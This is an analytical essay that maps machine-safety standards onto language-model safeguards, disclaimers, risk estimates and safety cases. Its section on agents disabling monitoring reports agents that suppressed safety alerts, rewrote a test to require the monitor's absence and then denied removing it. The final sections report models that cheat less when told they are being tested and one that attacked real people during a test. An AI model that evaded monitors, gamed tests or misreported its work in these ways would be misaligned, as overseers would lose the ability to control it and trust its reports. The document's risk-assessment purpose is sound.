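Machine operators also often defeat guards on purpose. In 2006, about 1,000 German safety experts estimated that protective devices had been tampered with on at least 37 percent of stationary industrial machines, according to DGUV, the umbrella body of the country's accident insurers. Nobody had a reliable estimate before that study, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006). Lüken (2006) concluded in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* that the safety profession was paying too little attention to the problem.

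A second survey, of 840 company safety specialists, ran from late 2019 to summer 2022. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports that the survey found tampering on more than a quarter of machines and attributed about 10,000 injuries a year to it, some of them fatal. Management mostly tolerated the tampering. Both surveys rely on specialists' estimates, so the difference between them is weak evidence of improvement. According to DGUV, manufacturers and operators already had a duty to prevent incentives for defeating safeguards by the time of the second survey.

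ISO 12100 lists several such incentives, and the second draft of its revision adds another. All have counterparts in the use of a language model.

| Incentive | At a machine | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The measure slows the work | The operator waits for a guard to unlock after every piece | A content check delays each answer by several seconds |
| It is difficult to use | A heavy hood has to go back on after each blade change | A chemist needs a week to complete the vetting form |
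| Other people are involved | A foreman tells operators to leave the guard open | A manager tells staff to approve whatever the agent asks |
| The user doesn't recognise it or thinks it unsuitable | A skilled joiner thinks the guard is for beginners | A nurse gets a crisis-line message in reply to a routine dosing question |
| It prevents a task (second draft only) | The guard won't close over an unusually large workpiece | The assistant refuses a harmless question about poisons |

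The draft's addition exactly describes a false refusal. In Obi and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also let through no unsafe tasks without SafeGate, but GPT-4o held back 48 percent of the safe tasks to ask for more information, and Gemini held back 80 percent. The paper's examples of needless caution include holding back a request to fetch a towel from a shelf. The owner of such a robot would soon look for a way to turn the questions off, which would also remove the protection against dangerous commands.

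False refusals are much rarer in a good chat product. At the 0.05 percent rate from the trial of Anthropic's newest classifiers, a person who sends 20 requests a day would get one about every 100 days. But people who work near a blocked subject, such as toxicologists and security testers, would get them more often, and they have the strongest incentive to bypass the guard. *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* describes DGUV's web application for rating how strong the incentive is to bypass a machine's safeguards. A model maker could similarly measure false refusals separately for each profession that depends on the product.

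Removing the incentives to defeat a guard works on people who only want to get on with their jobs. A joiner who takes off a guard is mainly risking his own fingers, and he may well keep one that doesn't get in his way. A fraudster puts other people's money at risk, and the classifier is meant to stop him, so making it more convenient for honest users gives him no reason to stop evading it. Experience in German machine shops supports the view that designers should expect people to defeat guards, but it offers little help with users who intend harm.

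### Guards that miss the same things as the model

Designers often add a second safeguard in case the first fails. If a trained refusal and a classifier each miss 5 percent of harmful requests, and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.25 percent. In a common-cause failure, several protections fail together for one shared reason, and the multiplication no longer works. Reliability engineers often describe this with a factor β, the share of failures that have a common cause:

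chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

where p is the failure rate of each. With p at 5 percent and β at 20 percent, both fail in about 1.2 percent of cases, more than four times as many as under independence.

On a machine, one electromagnetic disturbance might upset two identical sensors. In a language model product, the shared cause of failure is likely to be training. Many classifiers were trained on much the same text as the model they guard. If a new street name for a drug was in neither one's training text, the classifier and the model will both miss a request that uses it. SafeGate could have the same problem. If one model both plans the robot's actions and lists the hazards, the plan and the list can both leave out a danger the model never learned about.

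The second draft of ISO 12100 recommends diversity of design or technology to guard against common causes of failure. For a language model, that could mean adding a classifier from another developer, a probe, or a conventional program that checks amounts and addresses. Anthropic's probe and classifier made different mistakes, which is some evidence that diversity works. The conventional program differs most from the model, so it is the least likely to share the model's gaps, but it can check only what someone can write down as a rule. A classifier from another company may still share gaps that come from training on the same public web pages.

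An assessor can test for shared blind spots directly. The maker should run the same harmful requests through each protection separately and count the ones that all of them miss. With 10,000 requests and two protections that each miss 5 percent, about 25 joint misses are expected if the protections fail independently. If the count is 116, the number expected with β at 20 percent, the maker can't treat the protections as two independent barriers. Some excess over 25 is normal even with very different designs, because some requests are harder to recognise.

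### Guards that the owner can discard

ISO 12100 warns that programmable safety systems give people extra opportunities to defeat them unless the design and monitoring restrict access to the safety software. It also requires the designer to determine how much access people will have. Anyone who downloads a model's weights has complete access, and the maker gets no signal when someone runs the model without the classifier.

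An owner who unscrews a saw's guard endangers the people around that one saw, which stays in a workshop where an employer has legal duties and an inspector may visit. But a person who removes a model's protections can publish the altered copy, and everyone who downloads it gets an unprotected model without needing the skill to remove the protections themselves.

A guard shipped with the weights still has some value. Many companies that download a model want it to behave well in front of customers, and will run the classifier if it comes with the model and works properly. The maker can count it as a safeguard against mistakes by these users. But the maker should assume it won't stop anyone who wants to remove it, and should rely for that on measures such as filtering the training data, which leave less for the user to uncover. If those measures aren't enough, the maker can still keep the weights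 on its own servers.

### Agents that switch off their own monitoring

A saw can't remove its own guard, but an agent with permission to edit software may be able to edit the software that monitors it. OpenAI disclosed two such cases in October 2026. ABC News dates the first to 3 October and reports that OpenAI discovered the second on 6 October (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Both happened during routine internal coding work, which Zorz describes in detail (*OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, 2026).

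In the first case, a researcher asked an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from employees' feedback on Slack, and not to post anything there while searching. The monitor for misbehaviour then stalled. The agent concluded that the ban on messages did not cover automatic safety alerts, and a subagent handling part of the work agreed and warned against silencing them. The main agent then changed its mind and had the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received them, and the agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

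In the second case, GPT-6 Astra had to copy part of a program from a reference version. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When Astra passed the job to a subagent, it weakened that instruction to "as appropriate" to the reference code, and both agents treated this as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced the test that checked for monitoring with one that required it to be absent. When the user asked, Astra denied removing the monitor.

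Using two agents offered little protection here, since both read the weakened instruction the same way. In the first case the subagent objected but still carried out the order. Neither run stopped automatically, and OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity rating, the only one that immediately alerts its security team.

It is not clear why the agents did this. OpenAI thinks it could be "benign" over-persistence, or pursuing the task too stubbornly, but it is also investigating whether the models have a particular tendency to evade monitoring. It plans to compare matched test cases, rerun the agents from the same starting points and examine the models' internal activations. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. According to Zorz, the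 agent in those cases was still monitored, but the software it had launched was not.

The designer can fix the permissions without first settling the agents' motives. The second draft of ISO 12100 requires protection against unauthorised changes to safety-related software, but both agents had been asked to change the code they were working on. The monitor's settings, recipient list and tests should therefore be stored where the agent's account cannot write, and a person should approve every change. An assessor can check this by logging in with the agent's permissions and trying to turn the monitor off.

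OpenAI's remedies are only partial. It requires an automatic reviewer, Auto-Review, for all internal use of its Codex coding agent, and has given it specific instructions to block attempts to disable monitoring. The reviewer was already supposed to block attempts to get round security measures, so clearer instructions alone are not very reassuring. OpenAI also plans to require a documented safety case for the monitoring of each category of work, and to automatically shut down any work that falls short. The shutdown is more like an interlock, because it doesn't depend on an agent or a reviewer interpreting an instruction correctly.

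An automatic shutdown also makes the monitor's reliability more important. The trouble in the first case began when the monitor stalled and held up the work, which is the incentive that the draft of ISO 12100 adds to its list. If over-persistence is the right explanation, a monitor that often blocks legitimate tasks will give agents and their supervisors more occasions to look for a way around it.

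## Step three: warnings, instructions and documentation

Design changes and safeguards leave some risk, and in the third step the designer tells people about it. ISO 12100 treats writing this information as part of designing the machine. The second draft of its revision requires the information to cover:

- the intended use in every operating mode, with directions for safe and correct use
- the training and protective equipment that users need, and any guards they must add themselves
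- the risks that remain, including those from foreseeable misuse
- how to stop the machine, and what to do after an accident or breakdown
- how often to inspect the safety functions, and how to test them

Signals such as sirens and flashing lights also count as information for use. They must come before the hazardous event, and people must be able to tell them apart from every other signal.

The draft's list also includes any use that people can reasonably expect from the machine's name and description. This adds little for a bench saw, but a company that advertises a chatbot as an assistant for everyday life would have to give directions for everyday life, including situations such as a child's fever or an unpaid bill.

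### Five kinds of information and their readers

Language models have several counterparts to a machine's handbook. The system card is a report on how the model maker tested a new model and what problems it found. A usage policy lists what customers may not do. System builders also get technical documents, and users see on-screen notices and warnings inside the answers.

According to ISO/IEC Guide 51, a warning should describe the hazard, the harm it can do and the consequences of ignoring the warning. This test distinguishes a real warning from a disclaimer, and the last column of the table applies it to typical examples.

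| Information | Equivalent on a machine | Who reads it | Does it name a residual risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Technical data in the handbook | Assessors, researchers, some system builders | Often, but for the model in general and not for a particular product |
| Usage policy | List of prohibited uses | Lawyers, enforcement staff, few users | Rarely: it forbids uses but seldom explains what can go wrong |
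| Documents for system builders | Assembly instructions | Programmers | Sometimes, as with OpenAI's warning that its monitor may react too late |
| Notice on the screen | Sign on the machine | Most users, at least the first time | Usually not: "AI can make mistakes" names no harm |
| Warning in an answer | Siren or flashing light | The person who asked | "I'm not a doctor" doesn't, but "this medicine can cause dependence" does |

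The draft forbids signs that say only "Danger", and a notice that AI can make mistakes is hardly more informative. A parent who asks about a fever medicine would learn more from this:

> The dose above may be wrong. Too much paracetamol can damage a child's liver. Check the leaflet or ask a pharmacist before you give any.

System cards do better on Guide 51's test, but few users open them. Machine handbooks must give noise levels together with the measuring method and its uncertainty, and system cards could report a classifier's miss rate in the same way.

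A usage policy has some value if the company enforces it, for example by suspending accounts. In that case the suspension is the safeguard, and the policy only gives notice of it.

### What warnings change

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) found some benefit from a plain disclaimer, a fixed line reminding people to verify the information. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions and two photographs of jars of beans or sweets to count. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the logic questions, half the advice was wrong. When wrong advice differed from their first answer, participants rejected it 44 percent of the time without the disclaimer and 56 percent of the time with it. They followed good advice about as often in both cases.

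The disclaimer did not significantly improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad on the jars, or their accuracy on either task. Each participant saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues caution that people who see the same warning for months may learn to ignore it.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. Banners warning that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong lowered trust in it by up to 0.18 standard deviations, but people remained about as sure that they were in the right and were no more willing to make amends. The results don't rule out a small benefit,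 of up to about 0.2 standard deviations. Warnings about factual errors might work better, since flattery may be harder to discount.

Showing users the model's uncertainty can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), Villavicencio, Pan and Wang gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. Shading the uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. A score for each step of the reasoning made them less likely to check other sources, perhaps because the answer seemed to have been checked already. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

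Links to sources seem more useful. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Readers can check an answer against its source. Under Guide 51, instructions should similarly give users the means to avoid harm.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

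Explicit medical disclaimers have become rare in many models. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

| Year of the models' release | Answers with a disclaimer |
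|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Across all years, disclaimers were rarest in answers about medication safety and drug interactions, at 2.5 percent. The results for medical images are less clear. Sharma and colleagues report an average of 1.05 percent for 2025, but one of the four models from that year, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave disclaimers in 26 to 69 percent of its answers, depending on the type of image.

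Advice to see a doctor, which Sharma and colleagues did not count, remains very common. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in July 2025 on 227 questions from real patients. Of the 908 answers, 97 percent advised consulting a professional, and the advice was more pressing when the symptoms were more urgent. Only 4 of the 160 answers to the most urgent questions lacked a clear recommendation to see a professional.

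*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), the newest measurement, found the same split in 35,055 answers from 41 models to mental health questions. About 85 percent of the answers advised seeing a professional, and 11 percent included a disclaimer about the model's lack of qualifications. The 85 percent figure is approximate because the automated judge counted such advice more often than human coders did. Twenty-one of the models gave the disclaimer in fewer than 2 percent of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus gave it in 91 percent.

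The rate of disclaimers also depends on the task. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 82.8 percent of text answers about back pain but only 28 percent of answers about images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found them in 96.9 percent of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays. An assessor therefore needs figures for the product's own tasks.

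The decline is less worrying than it first appears, because "I am not a doctor" fails Guide 51's test: unlike "see a doctor today", it doesn't tell people what to do. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. Adapting disclaimers makes sense, but including one in every answer may not, since Guide 51 warns that unnecessary information reduces the value of essential information. The second draft of ISO 12100 describes a similar problem, "sensorial saturation", in which too many signals can lead people to defeat the warning devices. If nearly every answer recommends a doctor, people can judge the urgency of their case only by whether the answer says "see a doctor" or "go to hospital now".

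According to Reis and colleagues, the evidence that any of this protects patients is inconclusive. They cite one study in which disclaimers alone had little effect, and another in which people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional.

### When the model has to warn about its own errors

A language model can put a warning beside the risky advice and word it for the person asking, whereas a printed manual is the same for every reader, and its owner may not have opened it for a year. The model's warning is therefore more like a siren that sounds before a machine starts than like a handbook.

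Such warnings work well when the danger is part of the subject and the model has learned about it. Benzodiazepines, for example, are sedatives that can cause dependence. In Flathers and colleagues' study, 541 answers mentioned a benzodiazepine, and 539 of them included a warning about dependence, a time limit or a statement that the drug was not a first choice.

Warnings work much less well when the danger is the model's own mistake. A model that has learned a wrong dose may state it as fluently as a right one. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models how confident they were in their answers. When four models rated their confidence in words, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one was between 53 and 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Scores calculated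 from the models' token probabilities did better, at 62 to 80 percent. The stated ratings were better at predicting whether a model would later stand by its answer than whether the answer was right.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that the worst failures occurred when a model stated high confidence but its token probabilities showed real uncertainty. Disclaimers can also be poorly targeted. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no correlation between DeepSeek R1's disclaimers and its share of potentially harmful answers across ten fictional eye emergencies.

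This is another common-cause failure, like wiring an alarm to the sensor whose failure it should report. Asking the model several times does not solve the problem. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that the model can confidently repeat the same error, and recommends using low confidence to trigger an outside check.

The designer can also have separate software trigger the warning. For example, a conventional program could look for a medicine's name near a number of milligrams and show the dose from a licensed database beside the answer. This works for doses because they are easy to spot, but recognising unsafe questions in general is much harder, as Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) note in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*.

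Fitting the warning to the person is difficult because the model usually has only that person's words to go on. Flathers and colleagues wrote each case as if it came from a clinician, a relative or the patient. The models advised seeing a professional in 95 percent of answers to relatives and patients, but in 66 percent of answers to clinicians. The clinicians' versions were in medical shorthand, so a well-read patient who writes that way might get fewer warnings.

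A model that tailors its answer to a patient can also leave out something useful. Lisdexamfetamine is the only medicine that US regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked simply what it would recommend, the model mentioned the drug in 92 percent of answers to clinicians and 18 percent of answers to patients. An assessor should therefore ask the same question as several kinds of user and compare both the warnings and the advice.

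### How to spot substitution

Warnings, instructions and documentation must not replace a practicable design change or safeguard, but a supplier is unlikely to admit that they have. To check, the assessor can re-estimate the risks without counting any reduction that depends on someone reading something. Wherever an estimate rises sharply, the supplier should be able to produce a record of why the first two steps could not reduce the risk further.

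Suppliers often claim that a better measure was impracticable. The claim is weak if the supplier already uses the measure in another product or offers it only to business customers, or if a competitor includes it at a similar price. A rule is also not reducing much risk if the supplier's own logs record thousands of users breaking it every day.

The examples in this table are invented.

| Text the supplier relies on | What the designer could do | Substitution? |
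|---|---|---|
| "You are responsible for anything the agent buys." | Give the agent a prepaid card with a small balance | Yes |
| "Do not paste in personal data." | Mask names and account numbers before the text leaves the user's computer | Yes |
| "Not for medical advice", on a chatbot that answers health questions all day | Test the health answers, and show doses from a licensed source | Yes |
| "Check the facts in this letter before you send it." | Very little, if only the user knows the facts | No |

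The text is still needed after the missing measure is added. Masking software will miss some names, so users still need to be told not to paste in a customer list. That instruction covers the risk that remains after masking.

### Users who know the context

A model maker can reply that an open-ended tool is different because only the user knows the context. The parent knows the child's weight and allergies, and a manager who asks the model to draft a reference letter knows whether the employee did good work. The maker knows neither, so on this view a well-informed user is the best safeguard available.

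The reply is right about the letter but much weaker about the dose. A parent can supply the child's weight, but knowing it does not help them recognise a wrong dose.

The designer can also have the model ask for some of the context. In the study of hip X-rays, Gemini 1.5 Pro asked for more information in 98 percent of its answers, and GPT-4o did so in 61 percent. Making an assistant ask for a child's weight before it gives a dose, and give no dose if the parent doesn't know the weight, is a design change, while another product might have only a notice.

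Informing the user also does not protect other people exposed to the risk. For example, a tenant who receives an eviction letter that a landlord wrote with a chatbot does not see the notice on the landlord's screen.

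## A worked assessment, and deciding whether the risk is low enough

A wrong medicine dose illustrates the whole procedure well because each of the three steps changes a different number in the same calculation. The figures are invented and are not estimates for a real product.

### The dose calculation

Suppose the open chat assistant receives 10 million questions about doses a month. One answer in 1,000 is dangerous, users act on 5 percent of the dangerous answers without checking them, and 10 percent of those cases end in serious harm. Then

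people harmed = 10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 50 a month

The four factors stand for exposure, the hazardous event, the chance of avoiding harm, and severity.

The maker first changes the design so that conventional software looks up the dose in a verified table and inserts it into the answer. The model no longer supplies the number, but it still has to work out which medicine the parent means and read the child's weight correctly, so some dangerous answers remain. This example assumes that the change cuts dangerous answers to a tenth of their previous number.

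The second step is a classifier that checks each question together with the finished answer and withholds answers that look dangerous. It catches 80 percent of the remaining dangerous answers, or 40 percent if it tends to miss the same dangers as the model, a common-cause failure. Finally, a warning to check the leaflet cuts unchecked use from 5 to 4 percent. The experiments on warnings give no reason to expect a much larger effect.

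| Measures in place | Dangerous answers that reach users | Acted on unchecked | People seriously harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 500 | 50 |
| Dose table | 1,000 | 50 | 5 |
| Table and classifier (catches 80%) | 200 | 10 | 1 |
| The same, with the warning | 200 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Table and classifier (catches 40%) | 600 | 30 | 3 |
| The same, with the warning | 600 | 24 | 2.4 |

The dose table appears to account for nearly all of the reduction partly because it comes first. A classifier that caught 80 percent would have reduced the 50 to 10 by itself, but only to 30 with the blind spots. The dose table does not have that weakness.

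Now suppose the builder of the pharmacy tool extends it to check doses, using the same table and no classifier. It handles 200,000 questions a month, and pharmacists act on 1 percent of its dangerous results unchecked:

200,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.02 a month

That is about one person every four years. The pharmacy tool's estimate is far lower than the assistant's, mostly because the tool receives 50 times fewer questions. Per question, the risk is 1 in 10 million for the pharmacy tool and between 1 in 4 million and 1 in 12.5 million for the fully protected assistant. The pharmacy figure depends heavily on pharmacists' care. If pharmacists at a busy time approved 10 percent of results unread, the estimate would rise tenfold. The second draft of ISO 12100 requires designers to allow for the relatively low reliability of measures that depend on skill or training.

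### Measured inputs and guesses

| Input | How the maker could find it | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Number of dose questions | Count them in the logs | Good |
| Share of answers that are dangerous | Have pharmacists review a random sample | Good, if the sample is large |
| Effect of the dose table | Run the same questions with and without it | Good |
| Classifier's catch rate | Run it on answers already known to be dangerous | Fair |
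| Share acted on unchecked | Survey users, or plant wrong results in staff exercises | Poor for the assistant, fair for the pharmacy tool |
| Share of those that cause serious harm | Ask poisons centres and doctors | Poor, because it varies with the medicine and the error |
| Effect of the warning | Run an experiment | Poor, because people may stop noticing it |

Measuring the rate of a rare error requires reviewing many answers. If pharmacists read 10,000 answers and find ten dangerous ones, the true rate is probably between 5 and 18 in 10,000. Once the table is in place, reading another 10,000 would turn up about one dangerous answer, which is too few to distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from a rate of 5 in 10,000.

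The mix of questions in the sample matters too, as it does for a classifier's miss rate. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 percent relied mainly or only on the share of tests a model passed or failed. They object to treating that share as the probability of a failure in real use, and suggest weighting it by how often people really make each kind of request:

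estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

For doses, the error rate replaces the first term. Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous answer to 5.5 in 1,000 questions about children and 0.5 in 1,000 about adults. A test with equal numbers of both would give a rate of 3 in 1,000. If only one in ten questions in actual use concerns a child, the true rate is 1 in 1,000, as in the example. But more than half of the dangerous answers would then be about children, so the assessor should ask for a separate estimate for them.

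The two least certain inputs are the share of answers that people act on unchecked and the share of those cases that end in serious harm. If the first could be anywhere from 1 to 20 percent and the second from 2 to 20 percent, the estimate of 5 people harmed with only the table in place could be anywhere from 0.2 to 40. The tenfold reduction stays the same because the table acts on a different factor. The calculation is therefore much more reliable for comparing measures than for estimating the total number of people harmed.

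### New hazards from the measures themselves

After each step, the designer must check whether a measure has created a new hazard or made another risk worse. For the classifier, the obvious possibility is that it withholds an answer to an urgent question.

Suppose the classifier wrongly withholds 0.5 percent of good answers, or 50,000 a month. If one in 500 of these would have gone to someone in an emergency, and one in 50 of those people is seriously harmed by the delay, the classifier harms two people a month. If it also spares two people a month by catching 40 percent of dangerous answers, the total number of people harmed stays the same. At the 0.05 percent refusal rate from the trial of Anthropic's newest classifiers, withheld answers would harm only 0.2 people a month.

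The designer can also make a refusal less harmful. When the classifier withholds an answer, ordinary software could show a poisons centre's phone number and the relevant entry from the dose table instead of an apology.

A less obvious hazard is misplaced trust. If the assistant labels its doses "verified", people may stop checking whether it has understood which medicine they mean. If unchecked use rose from 5 to 10 percent, the number of people harmed with the table in place would rise from 5 back to 10. The maker could test for this by showing people the same answers with and without the label.

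### The checklist for adequate risk reduction

The second draft gives seven criteria for deciding, after the three steps, whether a designer has reduced the risk enough. All seven have some use for a language model.

| Criterion in the draft | What to check for the dose hazard |
|---|---|
| The designer has considered all operating conditions and interventions | Photographs of packaging, every supported language, and what happens while staff update the table |
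| Hazards are gone, or risks are at a tolerable level | The estimate, its range and the separate figure for children |
| The designer has dealt with any new hazards | Withheld answers in emergencies, and misplaced trust in the label |
| Users know enough about the residual risks | Whether the warning names the harm and says what to check |
| The measures are compatible with one another | Whether the classifier blocks the warning because it mentions an overdose |
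| The designer has considered non-professional use of a professional product | Whether a pharmacist might use the tool at home for a sick child |
| The measures do not harm working conditions or usability | Whether pharmacists get so many alerts that they stop reading them |

Most of these are factual questions that an assessor can answer by trying the product. The second requires judgement, and it has delayed the revision of the standard.

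### The dispute over tolerable risk

The draft uses the usual definition of tolerable risk but adds legal requirements as the minimum. It treats "acceptable risk" and "adequately reduced risk" as synonyms for tolerable risk. A note refers readers to the checklist for the criteria, but the checklist requires risks to be tolerable, so the definition is partly circular.

According to another, more helpful note, tolerable risk usually means the level at which further feasible measures, or more spending, would no longer reduce the risk significantly. By that standard, 2.4 people a month is not tolerable if a more independent classifier would reduce the figure to 0.8.

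According to IBF Solutions, the French labour ministry objects that the flowchart lets a designer stop too early, and wants it to link tolerable risk clearly to residual risk. Suppose the assistant's maker decides at the start that one serious injury per 200,000 questions is acceptable to society. On the ministry's reading of the chart, the maker could stop there, with 50 people harmed a month, and never add the dose table. If the maker takes the three steps first, it has to judge only the remaining harm, to 0.8 or 2.4 people a month.

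The draft's text gives the maker less discretion than the chart does, because it calls the three-step method essential and applies the checklist afterwards. The draft's supporters can also fairly argue that designers need a stopping point. ISO/IEC Guide 51 acknowledges that some risk remains in every product, and lists cost-effectiveness among the factors that determine how much is tolerable. An assessor can avoid much of the dispute by asking for evidence of the three steps before asking for a judgement about the remaining risk.

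Teichmann notes in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act sets no numeric thresholds for acceptable levels of harms such as bias or loss of privacy. He reads into it a principle from safety regulation called "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), under which a provider keeps reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Other scholars may not accept that reading, since they disagree about whether, and how far, the Act allows providers to consider costs.

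The dose example shows how such a test might work. Suppose a classifier from another developer costs €1 million a year and raises the catch rate from 40 to 80 percent. With the warning in place, it would spare 1.6 people a month, or about 19 a year, at roughly €52,000 each. A maker would struggle to call that cost grossly disproportionate. For the pharmacy tool, a classifier at the same price that caught 80 percent of dangerous results would spare one person in about five years, for more than €5 million. The builder could reasonably leave it out and spend the money on having pharmacists read the results.

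The draft allows a maker to compare its product with a similar machine, but only if that machine meets the safety standard for its type and has comparable uses, hazards, specifications and conditions of use. Open assistants have no such standard to meet, so showing that one is as safe as others on the market is weak evidence that its risk is low enough.

### Weaker estimates for people who mean harm

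The dose calculation works because parents aren't trying to get a wrong dose. The rate of dangerous answers may drift, but nobody is trying to raise it. A fraudster or would-be poisoner keeps trying after a refusal, so the miss rate measured in a test doesn't apply to real use. The number of people who try can also jump when someone publishes a method that works. For the gravest harms, there may be no past cases to check the estimate against.

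*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement from December 2025, reports that the institute's testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried. The time needed to find a universal method had risen from minutes to several hours, a roughly 40-fold increase. To estimate risk from that time, the developer also has to know how many people would give up before succeeding.

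### Arguing that the safeguards are sufficient

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes this wording from a UK Ministry of Defence standard and describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. The developer can argue that the model is unable to do the harm or, once it is able, that the safeguards control the risk.

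Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote a case of the second kind for an imaginary developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They follow the five-step guidance on evaluating safeguards from the UK AI Security Institute, where several of them work. In the first step, the developer states whom the safeguards must stop and from doing what. The second step describes the safeguards, the third and fourth cover the evaluation, and the fifth combines the evidence into an argument.

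In the example, the safeguards are meant to stop a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. They include trained refusals, classifiers on requests and answers, identity checks, account bans, and payments to people who report weaknesses. Paid testers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model gives) and records how long the testers took. Testers who would have lost their accounts continue, with extra time added to their recorded time. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

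The developer then converts this time into a risk estimate by estimating how long different people would persist and how likely they are to succeed after a given time, with and without the assistant. The figures below are invented. They are for 100 people a year and safeguards that take three months to evade.

| How long they will persist | People | Expected successes without the assistant | With an unprotected assistant | With a protected assistant |
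|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 6 months | 15 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 24 months | 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Total | 100 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

The assistant adds 0.35 expected successes a year without safeguards and 0.17 with them. The safeguards stop everyone who gives up within a month but barely slow the five most patient people, who account for most of the remaining increase. A developer who reported only that evasion takes three months would miss this difference.

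Clymer and colleagues attach three rules to the estimate. The developer doesn't release an assistant whose risk is above a threshold, and keeps testing after release. The developer also responds to new attacks before the risk reaches the threshold, by restricting access if necessary. They allow a month for the response and call that figure arbitrary, so the developer must also estimate the risk in a month when the safeguards suddenly stop working. In the invented example, that risk is one-twelfth of 0.35, or about 0.03.

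Setting out the argument in this form is useful because it shows what the conclusion depends on. The set of requests must represent what novices would ask, the testers must be better than novices at evading the safeguards, and the safeguards must stay in place. The developer also has to show that the assistant can't cause this class of harm except by helping novices along one route. That may be the hardest claim to support for a general-purpose model, because an expert might use the same answers differently. The case covers only one route to one kind of harm, so a developer would need other cases for the rest.

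The same form of argument works for the dose hazard. The maker might claim that the assistant seriously harms fewer than one person a month, which is true if the rate is 0.8 but not if it is 2.4. The claim therefore depends on whether the classifier shares the model's blind spots, so the maker should test that first.

### Models that recognise a test

The example safety case includes the claim that the model behaves the same in tests as in use. Pharmacists probably check more carefully in an exercise than on a busy Friday, and a model can also behave differently if it recognises a test.

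Newer models recognise tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's own investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to be the most aware of their own situation among its recent models. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2's internal activity showed it treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. An assessor needs that estimate because recognising a test does no damage if the model behaves the same either way.

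A small experiment suggests that a model's behaviour in a test may not match its behaviour in use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs on a task that tempted it to cheat, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, an assessor who saw only the 7 percent would underestimate the rate of cheating about fivefold.

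Bad behaviour in a test counts against a model even if the model recognises the test. During a hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. By the same reasoning, good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence than it looks.

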